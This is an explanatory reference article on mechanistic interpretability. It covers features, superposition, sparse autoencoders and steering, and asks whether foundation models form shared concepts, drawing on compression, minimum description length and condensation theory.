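# Internal concepts in foundation models and how they differ from ordinary learned features

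## Features, concepts and how to tell them apart

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on a broad collection of text, images or other data, and then put to many uses. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Between input and output, the model computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that parts of these lists track recognisable things, such as the colour red, a closing bracket or the language of a sentence. They call these internal variables features. The field that studies features and the computations that connect them is called mechanistic interpretability.

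Many features track something small, such as a single word. Others respond to one thing in several languages, or in both text and pictures. Some of these may work as single abstractions that connect parts of the training data with little in common on the surface, rather than just detecting a local pattern. Researchers often call such an abstraction a concept. But "concept" has at least four meanings in this literature and "feature" at least three, so some of the disagreement about what models contain is about how to use these words.

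### From pretraining to activations

Pretraining is the long first phase of training. For a language model, the task is next-token prediction. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average penalty. Other foundation models have other tasks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) mentions predicting hidden image patches and contrastive alignment, in which a model learns to match, for example, pictures with their captions.

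None of these tasks explicitly involve concepts. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) conclude that a model will learn to distinguish two kinds of input if doing so improves its predictions, and will never learn to otherwise.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Every token has a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, that passes up through the stack, and each layer adds something to it:

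h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the information at the token's own position. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token or image patch.

### Features as directions

A feature sometimes corresponds to a single neuron, meaning one number in a layer. For example, some neurons in vision models respond to curves. But most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things, so researchers now mostly look for features as directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of many neurons. The dot product φ·h measures how strongly a feature with direction φ is present in an activation h.

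*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template produces a larger output when the match is better. Second, each layer begins with a linear operation, so it can read a feature that lies along a direction in one step, but would need several steps to decode a more complicated representation. Third, what the network learns about a direction can generalize to inputs far from the ones it learned from.

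The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are roughly sums of such directions, each multiplied by its current strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence and separates a strong version, which says that every concept is best described by a direction, from a weak version, which says that some concepts are. The weak version has a good deal of support, but there are known counterexamples to the strong one, such as features that extend over several interacting subspaces. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

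A model can hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but features can also use nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of those grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks that had to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

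Packing features together makes them interfere with each other. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, on each of its neighbours. The network's nonlinear step can remove these false readings by applying a threshold just above 0.31. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while the two real ones read only 0.19 because each lowers the other by 0.81. The threshold then keeps the absent feature and removes the real ones. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is a reasonable assumption for text. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, a passage about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to need much about quantum physics.

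Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Three tools

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo the packing by rewriting an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rewritten activation, z lists the strength of each dictionary entry, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term penalises differences between ĥ and h, and the second penalises the use of many entries. Researchers then look at the inputs on which an entry is most active to work out what it might stand for.

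Steering means adding a vector, often one of these dictionary directions, to the model's activations while it runs and observing how the output changes. If adding a candidate "French" direction turns an English answer into a French one, the direction can at least influence the choice of language.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", copies one activation from that run into a run on "The capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

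### What "feature" can mean

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that are called "features", including single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that carry out one job). It attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Three broader ideas underlie these uses of the term.

In one sense, a feature is a computational primitive, a variable in the algorithm that the network runs, much as a compiled program still has the variables its programmer wrote. This is the most ambitious sense, and there may be no single correct algorithm to recover. In another sense, a feature is a property of the input, such as redness or being in French. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, shows that influential papers switch between meaning a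 thing inside the network and a thing outside it, sometimes within one article. Philosophers avoid this confusion by calling the internal thing the vehicle and the thing it stands for the content. In the last, purely practical sense, a feature is whatever a dictionary method returns.

Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature and tentatively settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

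The senses of "feature" can pick out different things even in a very simple case. Suppose a layer holds two independent variables, language (English or French) and number (singular or plural). Each of the four values has its own direction of length 1, and all the directions are perpendicular. Every word then needs two active directions, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary of the same size could instead have one entry for each combination: English singular, English plural, French singular and French plural. It also reconstructs the activations perfectly, but with one active entry of strength 1.41. The sparse autoencoder's penalty is therefore lower for this dictionary, even though the network's own variables are language and number. A researcher who equates features with dictionary entries will report four narrow features, while one looking for computational primitives will say that the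 method missed both variables.

Here, a feature is a variable, usually a direction, that one can read from a model's activations and that tracks some property of the input or upcoming output. Under this definition, the model may or may not use the feature.

### What "concept" can mean

Some methods treat having a concept, such as that of a cat, as being able to sort cats from everything else. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, connects this with the old distinction between a concept's extension, which is the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning, which includes inferences such as "a cat is an animal". Testing with concept activation vectors uses only extensions. The user supplies examples of the concept and random counterexamples, and the method finds the direction that best separates the two sets. The weakness is that any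 set of examples fits many concepts. Räz notes that where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may have picked up a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

Other work treats a concept as a human category. Network dissection, a method for vision models, compares the image regions that activate a neuron with regions labelled by a segmentation program, so it can find only concepts that the program can label. Barez and colleagues instead define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it.

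Beckmann and Queloz set a more specific requirement. In their view, the core function of a concept is to unify different descriptions, images or encounters by representing them all as manifestations of one thing.

One philosophical tradition also ties concepts to the possibility of error. It starts from a puzzle posed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which Landau and Keren apply to machine learning. Suppose an internal state activates whenever a dog is in view, but in bad light it also activates for a horse. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "dog or horse in bad light" and was never wrong. Correlation alone therefore can't explain how the state could mean "dog" and be mistaken about the horse. The usual answer is that the state means "dog" because its function is to respond to dogs. In animals, this function comes from evolution. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of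 the theory is more useful for artificial networks because it allows functions to come from learning and from a stable record of successful use. What later parts of the system do with the state also matters.

### Conditions for representing something

Philosophers have turned these ideas into checklists. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that together suffice for an internal state R to represent something, z:

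- R carries information about z, in the sense that their mutual information, H(R) − H(R|z), is above zero (H measures uncertainty, so knowing z must reduce the uncertainty about R);
- the system can exploit that information;
- doing so enables behaviour related to z that is robust, meaning that small changes in the circumstances don't upset it;
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

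The information condition alone is very weak, because almost everything correlates with something. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink used to print it, but travellers don't use that information to navigate.

An earlier list of criteria by the philosopher Harding (2023) required information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Yetman rejects the third, arguing that a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will still serve a driver who keeps to the highways, so accuracy and error don't by themselves explain success and failure. Yetman may be right about the definition, but errors are still very useful as evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that has to judge whether two items are the same as part of its task, and that has an internal variable for sameness. If the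 variable takes the value "same" for two different items and the network then gives the wrong label, the error helps to show what the variable stands for.

Harding and Yetman also disagree about scope. Harding's conditions apply relative to one task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and that a representation should likewise help to explain behaviour across a range of tasks. Yetman's standard seems better for the question of shared abstractions. One complication is that further training can give an existing representation a new role, as *Use and usability* (2026) observes, so there may be several right answers to what a state is for.

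The causal condition is the hardest to meet in practice. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested the representations in several networks against criteria that Fodor set for concepts. The representations met several of the criteria but failed those about causality. The networks are old now, but it's still much easier to find information inside a model than to show that the model uses it.

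### How much a feature already amounts to

Beckmann and Queloz take a relatively generous view, counting the formation of a feature as a basic kind of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections, and they divide understanding in language models into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms a feature that connects diverse manifestations of one entity or property, such as a Golden Gate Bridge feature that responds to images and to text in several languages. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, or keeps track of a changing situation, such as the position in a board game. It has principled understanding when a compact circuit replaces a store of memorised facts and also gives the right answer in new cases, as in a small network that learned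 a general method for clock-style addition.

A sceptic may object that any system that predicts well has to break the data down into some hidden variables, and that these will correlate with whatever produced the data. A variable that correlates with bridges need not be about bridges. One reply adds the conditions of causal role and function. A feature has the right causal role if intervening on it changes the output in ways that fit its supposed content. It has a function because training is a form of selection, and it can perform that function badly. This is a reasonable answer for features that researchers have intervened on, but dictionary methods return millions of features, and the objection still applies to the untested ones.

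Beckmann and Queloz also concede that a model runs many mechanisms side by side, a "motley mix" of real unifiers, memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts. So a model can contain a concept and still produce a particular answer without using it.

On a stricter view, most features are too local to count as concepts. Some known problems with sparse autoencoders support this view. Barez and colleagues describe how an entry in a small dictionary can split into several narrower entries in a larger one. Sometimes the split is an improvement, as when an entry for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks. In other cases, the new entries only detect the token "bank" in any context. Another problem is absorption, where an entry for words that start with S fails to activate on "short" because a separate entry for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Retraining from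 a different random start also often recovers fewer than half of the entries.

It's unclear how much of this comes from the model and how much from the dictionary. The example with language and number shows that a sparsity penalty can produce narrow entries even when the network's own variables are general, so narrow entries don't prove that the model lacks concepts. Still, when entries are narrow, we can't treat the number of entries as the number of concepts.

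The two views differ on what counts as "diverse manifestations of one thing". A detector for one word in a sense unifies thousands of sentences, since the word occurs in all of them. If that is enough, nearly every feature is a concept, and the term doesn't help distinguish concepts from ordinary features.

### A working test

The test below is this reference's own working test. It borrows from the positions above and has no official standing in the field. A feature, or a group of features that act together, counts as a concept to the extent that it has these five properties:

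- breadth: it responds across distant data, meaning training examples that share few surface properties (words, language, format, topic, modality) but depend on a common fact, rule or entity;
- specificity: it responds to little else;
- invariance: its form in the activations stays nearly the same when the surface changes and the meaning does not;
- shared causal use: several tasks read the same variable, so that changing it changes all of them in the expected way;
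- economy: one copy replaces several.

Breadth is easy to achieve without specificity, because a variable that is always active responds to everything. It is also easy to achieve without invariance, because the sum of an English detector and a French detector responds to both languages even though the model keeps two separate encodings.

The first of two invented candidates is a detector for the English word "opposite". It is active in geometry textbooks, street directions and dating advice, but only because these passages share a surface property, the word itself. It is about as specific as a feature can be. It fails on invariance because it stays at zero for the French word "contraire" and for the list "hot, cold, tall, short", which contains the relation but not the word. Several tasks may well use it, since spelling and translating the word both depend on its presence, so it partly meets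 the criterion of shared causal use. It does not meet the economy criterion, because a model has no need for a second detector for the same word.

The other candidate is a variable for the relation "opposite of". It is broad because it is active when the model completes "the opposite of small is", "le contraire de petit est" and "das Gegenteil von klein ist", and also when the model continues a list of antonyms that never names the relation. To count as specific, it must be inactive on synonyms and translations; otherwise it may only represent "some relation between words" or even "quiz question". To count as invariant, it must lie along nearly the same direction in the French activations as in the English ones.

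To test whether different computations use the same variable, a researcher has to intervene on it. They could copy the variable's value from the French run into an English prompt that asks for a synonym of "small". If the answer changes from "little" to "large", the English computation can use a value that came from French text. If changing the variable also affects whether the model judges two sentences to contradict each other, another task depends on it too.

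Economy is the hardest part to establish, because one has to show that the model has no separate copies for each language, or at least does not use them. Sharing also does not always reduce the amount of machinery. Suppose a model handles three relations (opposite, plural and capital city) in 20 languages, and each piece of machinery counts as one unit. Separate mechanisms take 60 units, while three shared variables with 20 routes in and 20 routes out take 43. With only one relation, separate mechanisms take 20 units and a shared variable with its routes takes 41. On this crude count, a shared variable saves machinery only if the routes to and from it also serve other purposes.

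Many cases fall between these two. A detector for "opposite" might also respond to "opposites", then to "contrary" and "reverse", then to the French and German words, then to antonym pairs that appear without any word for the relation. Each step adds some breadth and invariance, and it is hard to say which one turns the feature into a concept. A variable in an actual model might work for a dozen European languages but not for Korean, or it might be shared by all languages in the middle layers and split up again near the output. The difference between an ordinary feature and a concept may therefore be one of degree, and scoring a feature on each of the five parts will often be more informative than a yes or no.

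## Why shorter descriptions of data favour shared abstractions

One mark of a concept is that a single copy replaces several. According to a well-known argument, trained models should contain such shared copies, because predicting text well means compressing it, and good compression states repeated content only once. A good predictor should therefore store each fact, rule or entity in one place. The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical result, but it is much less clear that training pushes a model towards storing things once.

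### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a text to a receiver, and both have the same language model. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses the model's probabilities to turn the text into a short message. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the actual first token had a probability of 1/2, the sender keeps its piece, which has width 1/2, and divides that among the possible second tokens. If the actual second token had a probability of 1/4, the remaining piece has width 1/8. The message is a number inside that piece, which takes about three binary digits to specify. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers each token by checking which piece contains the number.

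A token to which the model gave probability p adds −log₂ p bits to the compressed text, so a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit and a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits. This is the pretraining penalty measured in bits, and its average is the cross-entropy loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that rounding adds only a bit or two to the whole message, so lowering the loss and shortening the compressed text are the same task.

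"Language Modeling Is Compression" reports that Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the program gzip. Although its training data was mostly text, Chinchilla also compressed image patches to less than half their size and recorded speech to about a fifth, better than the specialised formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (about 30%). Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the image and speech files larger. So something that a large model learns from text carries over to very different data. It needn't be a concept that text and images share, because the model may just be continuing patterns from earlier in the same file.

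### Counting the model too

All this assumes that the receiver already has the model. If not, the sender has to transmit that as well. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the hypothesis that makes the whole transmission shortest. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write the quantity to minimise as

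|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, which for a neural network means its architecture and weights. |D:H| is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the hypothesis, which is the cross-entropy loss summed over the data.

A model that guesses at random has a tiny |H| but doesn't shorten the data. A model that contains a verbatim copy of the data brings |D:H| down to zero but makes |H| as long as the original data. The shortest total usually lies between these extremes, with the regularities in |H| and the noise in |D:H|. Adding a regularity to the model shortens the total if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves across all the data.

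Measuring |H| is hard. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does what the model does, but no procedure can compute it in general. Counting 16 bits for every parameter is easy but can greatly overestimate |H|, because many weights can change without much effect on the model's predictions, so the sender doesn't need to state them precisely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that there is a code in which the model's share of the message grows roughly as λ log n, where n is the number of examples and λ is smaller when a larger volume of weight settings gives nearly the same predictions. In the classical theory λ is half the number of parameters, but for neural networks it can be far lower.

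### A storage example

Suppose a model has to store N facts of b bits each and answer questions about them in L languages. It could keep a separate store for each language, which takes L·N·b bits. Or it could keep one shared store and add an access route for each language that takes a question in that language, finds the right fact and produces an answer. If each route takes r bits, the total is N·b + L·r.

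Let b = 10, L = 2 and r = 40,000. Separate stores then take 20N bits, and the shared store takes 10N + 80,000 bits.

| Number of facts | Separate stores (bits) | Shared store (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| 8,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 |

With two languages, sharing shortens the description only above 8,000 facts. Below that, the routes add more length than they save by removing duplication. In general, the break-even point is L·r / ((L − 1)·b), so with 20 languages it falls to about 4,200 facts, and it never falls below r/b, which is 4,000 here. Because a shared abstraction shortens the description only when enough data depends on it, we should expect separate, narrow features for things that are rare in the training data, even in a model that compresses perfectly.

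If the training text states every fact in both languages, the two designs predict it equally well, so |D:H| is the same for both and only |H| differs. But if some facts appear only in English, only the shared store can supply them in French, so sharing also improves predictions on new French text.

### Predicting when a network changes features

The same kind of break-even calculation can be tested on real networks. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply it to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions even when more complicated ones fit better. For a classifier that relies on a particular feature, the description length of N labelled examples is

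(bits to describe the classifier) + N × (bits per label that remain)

The total description length is a straight line when plotted against N, the number of labels. The line for a crude feature starts low and climbs steeply, while the line for a complicated but accurate feature starts high and climbs slowly. The predicted switch from the crude feature to the accurate one comes where the lines cross. The value of N at that point is the difference in bits needed to describe the two models, divided by the difference in bits per label.

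One test used images of coloured handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether each digit was at least 5. In one setting, the colour matched the label 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while the shape determined the label completely. If a rule for reading the shape took, say, 8,100 more bits to describe than a rule for reading the colour, the shape rule would give a shorter total description for more than 10,000 images.

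In another setting, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape alone could predict the label at most 85% of the time. Colour alone could not predict the label, because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. But the last column of pixels in each image contained a watermark, one of 100 random patterns, that indicated which meaning applied. A network that memorised all the patterns could therefore get every label right.

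Marty and colleagues used prequential coding to estimate how many bits it takes to describe a classifier. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block the sender and receiver retrain the same network on everything sent so far. The early blocks take many bits because the network has learned little. The classifier's description length is the number of bits used beyond what the finished network would have needed to send the same labels. On a plot of loss against the amount of data, this is the area between the curve and its final level. They repeated this estimate for each feature, using images in which they had shuffled all the other features.

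They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of many sizes and measured how far accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature across the test images. The observed switch points were close to the predicted ones, with a correlation of 0.976. Noisier colours made the network switch to shape earlier, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch from shape to watermarks.

The theory only partly matched the experiments. It compares classifiers that each use one type of feature, so it predicts sudden switches, but the real networks shifted gradually and mixed features near the crossing point. The experiments also covered only small networks with two hidden layers, because the method requires training a new network for every point on the curve.

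A more basic worry is that the description length here measures how quickly this kind of network learns a feature. It is not very surprising that networks use the features they learn quickly, and the result would look much the same if speed of learning were the cause and length had no effect.

Compression does not always favour the feature a person would call the concept. In the watermark setting, given enough data, the network switched from using the digit's shape to using a lookup table of 100 arbitrary patterns, because the table predicted the labels better.

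### The training loss has no term for |H|

Ordinary pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is |D:H| alone, the length of the data given the model. It leaves out the length of the model itself, which can be large. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues added this to the compressed size of one gigabyte of Wikipedia, the total rose from 8.3% of the original size to 14,008%. This comparison exaggerates the model's share, because one gigabyte is tiny next to a training set and two bytes per parameter overstates the model's true description length. Still, the loss would have been the same if the model had stored every fact twice.

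Direct measurements don't suggest that training shortens the model either. Urdshals and colleagues took checkpoints of the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Over much of training, later checkpoints needed finer rounding to stay within that limit. By this measure |H| grows as the model learns, as one would expect of a model that is absorbing information.

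In one sense, ordinary training does account for the information needed to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prequential code never transmits the model, so it needs no separate penalty for complexity. In large-scale pretraining, most batches contain text the model has not seen before, so the loss summed over the run is roughly a prequential code length. In the storage example, a network with separate stores incurs 10 bits of loss twice for each fact, while a network that shares incurs them only once, after it has learned the routes. Sharing therefore lowers the total loss over the run.

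However, each step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, only reduces the loss on the current batch, starting from the current weights. It doesn't compare whole training runs, but developers do when they choose the architectures and training methods whose loss falls fastest. That choice may select for networks that readily form shared abstractions.

### Limited capacity

If the loss doesn't penalise long descriptions, something else must, and one candidate is the model's limited capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings. These strings have no pattern to learn, so any bits the model saves in encoding them must come from memorisation. The total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data the researchers added.

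Models trained on real text memorised individual samples until they reached capacity. When the dataset exceeded that capacity, they memorised individual samples less and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model at capacity has to share information between training examples to save space.

In the storage example, a model with room for 190,000 bits, or about 53,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each, can hold 10,000 facts in one shared store but not in two separate ones. Limited capacity also favours shared storage in large models. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about one bit per 520 tokens.

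But lack of room to memorise can't be the whole explanation for why models generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime number. Many of the models with room for all the training answers generalised immediately, without memorising them first.

The outcome depended on which solution the network reached sooner. Song and Ye measured how long each model took to learn division and to memorise the same amount of random data. Small models learned the rule faster than they could memorise, while larger models memorised faster. Beyond a certain size, models memorised the training answers first and learned the rule only later, a delay known as grokking. That size correlated with the size at which the two learning times were equal, though with a consistent offset. Extra capacity therefore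 makes memorisation more likely by making it faster.

### Weight decay and gradient descent

Weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, may also favour shared abstractions. On one account of grokking, a general solution can produce answers as confident as those of a memorised solution while using smaller weights, so the penalty gradually favours the general solution. In some simple models, weight decay also limits the nuclear norm of a matrix, which tends to be small when the matrix reuses a few directions.

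A network with small weights can still have a long description. Abudy and colleagues compare a weight of 0.1 with a weight of 0.02234. The second is smaller but takes more bits to write as a fraction, because it is 1117/50,000 rather than 1/10. In principle, a network could encode an entire corpus in the digits of a single small weight. Limited precision and noisy updates make this extreme unrealistic in real training, but it shows that weight decay can shrink weights without reducing |H|.

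Gradient descent may also be biased towards simple solutions. The theorem of Urdshals and colleagues suggests one possible reason, which is that solutions with short descriptions fill a larger volume of weight space, so a random search would be more likely to find one. But the theorem is about codes and does not show where gradient descent goes. The results of Song and Ye instead suggest that gradient descent favours solutions it can learn quickly, and the fastest solution to learn need not be the shortest.

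### Adding description length to the objective

Abudy and colleagues tested what happens when training does penalise |H|. They started from small recurrent networks that perfectly solved simple language tasks, such as producing some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then searched for improvements under different penalties using a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks.

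With the |H| penalty, the search kept the perfect networks or found shorter ones that did nearly as well. With weight decay or no penalty, the networks grew and began to fit chance patterns in the training sample. On a toy version of English, the loss on test sentences was 2% above the best possible value with the |H| penalty, 21% above with weight decay and 39% above with no penalty.

Description length in this form is not differentiable, so gradient descent can't minimise it. When the researchers started gradient descent from perfect networks, it moved away from them, with or without weight decay. On the task with a's and b's, without weight decay, the description of the weights grew from 274 to 5,524 bits, while the test loss hardly changed. Much of that growth may come from writing the weights as fractions, because a tiny change can turn a short fraction into a long one.

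*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a differentiable description-length objective for transformers that gives weights shorter descriptions when they cluster around a few values. The paper also proves that, in the limit of large models, objectives of this type can compress any dataset as well as the best possible two-part code, up to a constant.

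They then tried their objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer with weights set by hand needed about 870 bits and was right on every longer string. Training from random weights with the same objective reached a 2.8-million-bit solution that was right on 60.4% of longer strings, hardly better than the 56.4% from ordinary training. The short solution scored far better on the objective, but the optimiser never reached it. So even a penalty on |H| would not guarantee shared abstractions, because gradient descent might not reach them.

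### Compression, generalisation and limited computation

There is also evidence that networks with shorter descriptions generalise better. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) computed the extra bits in the prequential code for 540 image classifiers. They prove that, under certain conditions, this number is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, and they relate it to the information bottleneck, a theory about compression in a network's activations. The extra bits had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 when the gap was measured in loss.

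That is a strong result, but some of the correlation follows from how the extra bits are calculated. They come from the losses of partly trained networks on images they have not yet seen, minus the final network's loss on its training images, and this difference is already close to a generalisation gap. The proof also assumes that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. Large language models generally don't fit their training text that well, and Yang and colleagues did not test any.

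*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the shortest description is the right target for learners with limited computing power. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The shortest description of a game is those rules and the starting grid. But applying the rules step by step takes a lot of computation, and a learner without enough computing power does better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. These objects are not in the rules, and knowing about them makes the model longer.

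Finzi and colleagues use the term epiplexity for the structure that such a learner extracts. They estimate it roughly by the same area under the loss curve that Marty and colleagues used to measure a model's description length. They argue that a model can reuse the circuits it learns on apparently unrelated data, although high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the model will do better on any particular task.

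Limited computation seems a better reason than brevity alone to expect abstractions in large models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each prediction, so a variable that summarises a long calculation is useful even if it takes extra bits to store. But a model could give a short description of the data and compute its predictions in few steps while still spreading information about a fact over many variables, none of which stands for that fact alone.

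## Theories of which shared variables a good model should contain

The shortest code for a dataset need not contain any separate concepts. With arithmetic coding, for example, a receiver has to decode everything before the last sentence of a text to find out what that sentence was about. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) points out a similar problem in algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest program that outputs given data. Because the mathematics only measures the program's length, the program could be an incomprehensible mess, although people often imagine it would resemble a scientific theory of the data.

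Two recent theories try to specify which shared variables a good model should contain. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) scores a representation by how much of it must be read to answer questions about parts of the data. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for variables that can be recovered from any good model of the same data. Under certain conditions, both theories imply that different good models agree about the abstractions behind the data.

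### How condensation scores a representation

Demski compares condensation to running an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook labelled with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to keep the fetched pile small, regardless of the size of the whole library or how hard the clerk has to think.

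Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the notebook for each subject explains them, a visitor who asks about both subjects gets the explanation twice. With a separate notebook on differential equations, labelled for both subjects, the clerk fetches the explanation once. Separating out what several answers have in common therefore improves the score, but only because visitors can ask several questions at once. If they always asked one, a self-contained notebook for each question would be ideal.

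In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables, which Eisenstat calls given variables. The notebooks are latent variables, unobserved quantities posited to explain what the given variables have in common. Each label is a latent variable's scope, the set of given variables that the latent contributes to. Together, the latents whose scope includes a given variable must be enough to reconstruct it.

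The cost of a query about a set A of given variables is called the conditioned score:

score(A) = sum of H(Y_B | Y_above B) over all scopes B that overlap A

Here Y_B is the latent with scope B, Y_above B is all the latents whose scope contains B and something more, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The formula conditions on the broader latents because any query that involves a narrow latent also involves the broader ones, so the narrow one doesn't need to repeat their contents.

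The score for A can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in A, which is the information they contain together. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every query.

### Three tokens and four bits

Suppose a fair coin flip determines a topic, either animals or tools. Three more flips then determine three tokens, each of which is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One possible result is "cat dog cat". The three tokens together carry four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. A single token carries two bits, since it is equally likely to be any of the four words. Two tokens together carry three bits, because they share the topic.

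A trivial representation stores each token whole, as a two-bit latent with only that token in its scope. The correct representation stores the topic once, with scope {1, 2, 3}, and adds a one-bit latent for each word. A misfiled representation gives the topic the scope {2, 3}. This scope excludes token 1, so the latent for token 1 needs two bits to include a second copy of the topic.

A query about tokens 1 and 2 takes 2 + 2 = 4 bits in the trivial representation. In the correct one it takes 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each word. In the misfiled one it takes 4 bits, two for token 1, one for the topic and one for the second word. A query about all three tokens takes 6 bits in the trivial representation, 4 in the correct one and 5 in the misfiled one.

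The table adds two representations that compress the data as well as possible. The single block stores all four bits in one latent with scope {1, 2, 3}. The left-to-right code stores token 1 in full and then only what is new in each later token, much as in next-token prediction. Its latent for token 1 also has scope {1, 2, 3}, because reconstructing the later tokens requires the topic it contains.

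| Representation | Token 2 | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single block | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Left to right | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Trivial | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Misfiled | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Correct | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The correct representation has the lowest possible value in every column. Ordinary compression minimizes only the last column, where the single block and the left-to-right code do equally well, but they do worse on queries about parts of the data. For example, to identify token 2, a reader of the left-to-right code has to read all of token 1, including the irrelevant detail of whether it was "cat" or "dog".

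### When two condensations must agree

A condensation is perfect only if each latent can be recovered from any single given variable in its scope, and the latents depend on one another only through latents with larger scopes. The example meets both conditions, since any one word is enough to identify the topic and the three word choices are independent.

For any scope, a condensation's latent with that scope can be grouped with all its latents whose larger scopes contain that scope. Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same data are both perfect, each one's group determines the other's. In the example, every perfect condensation therefore has the topic bit, in some form, at scope {1, 2, 3}.

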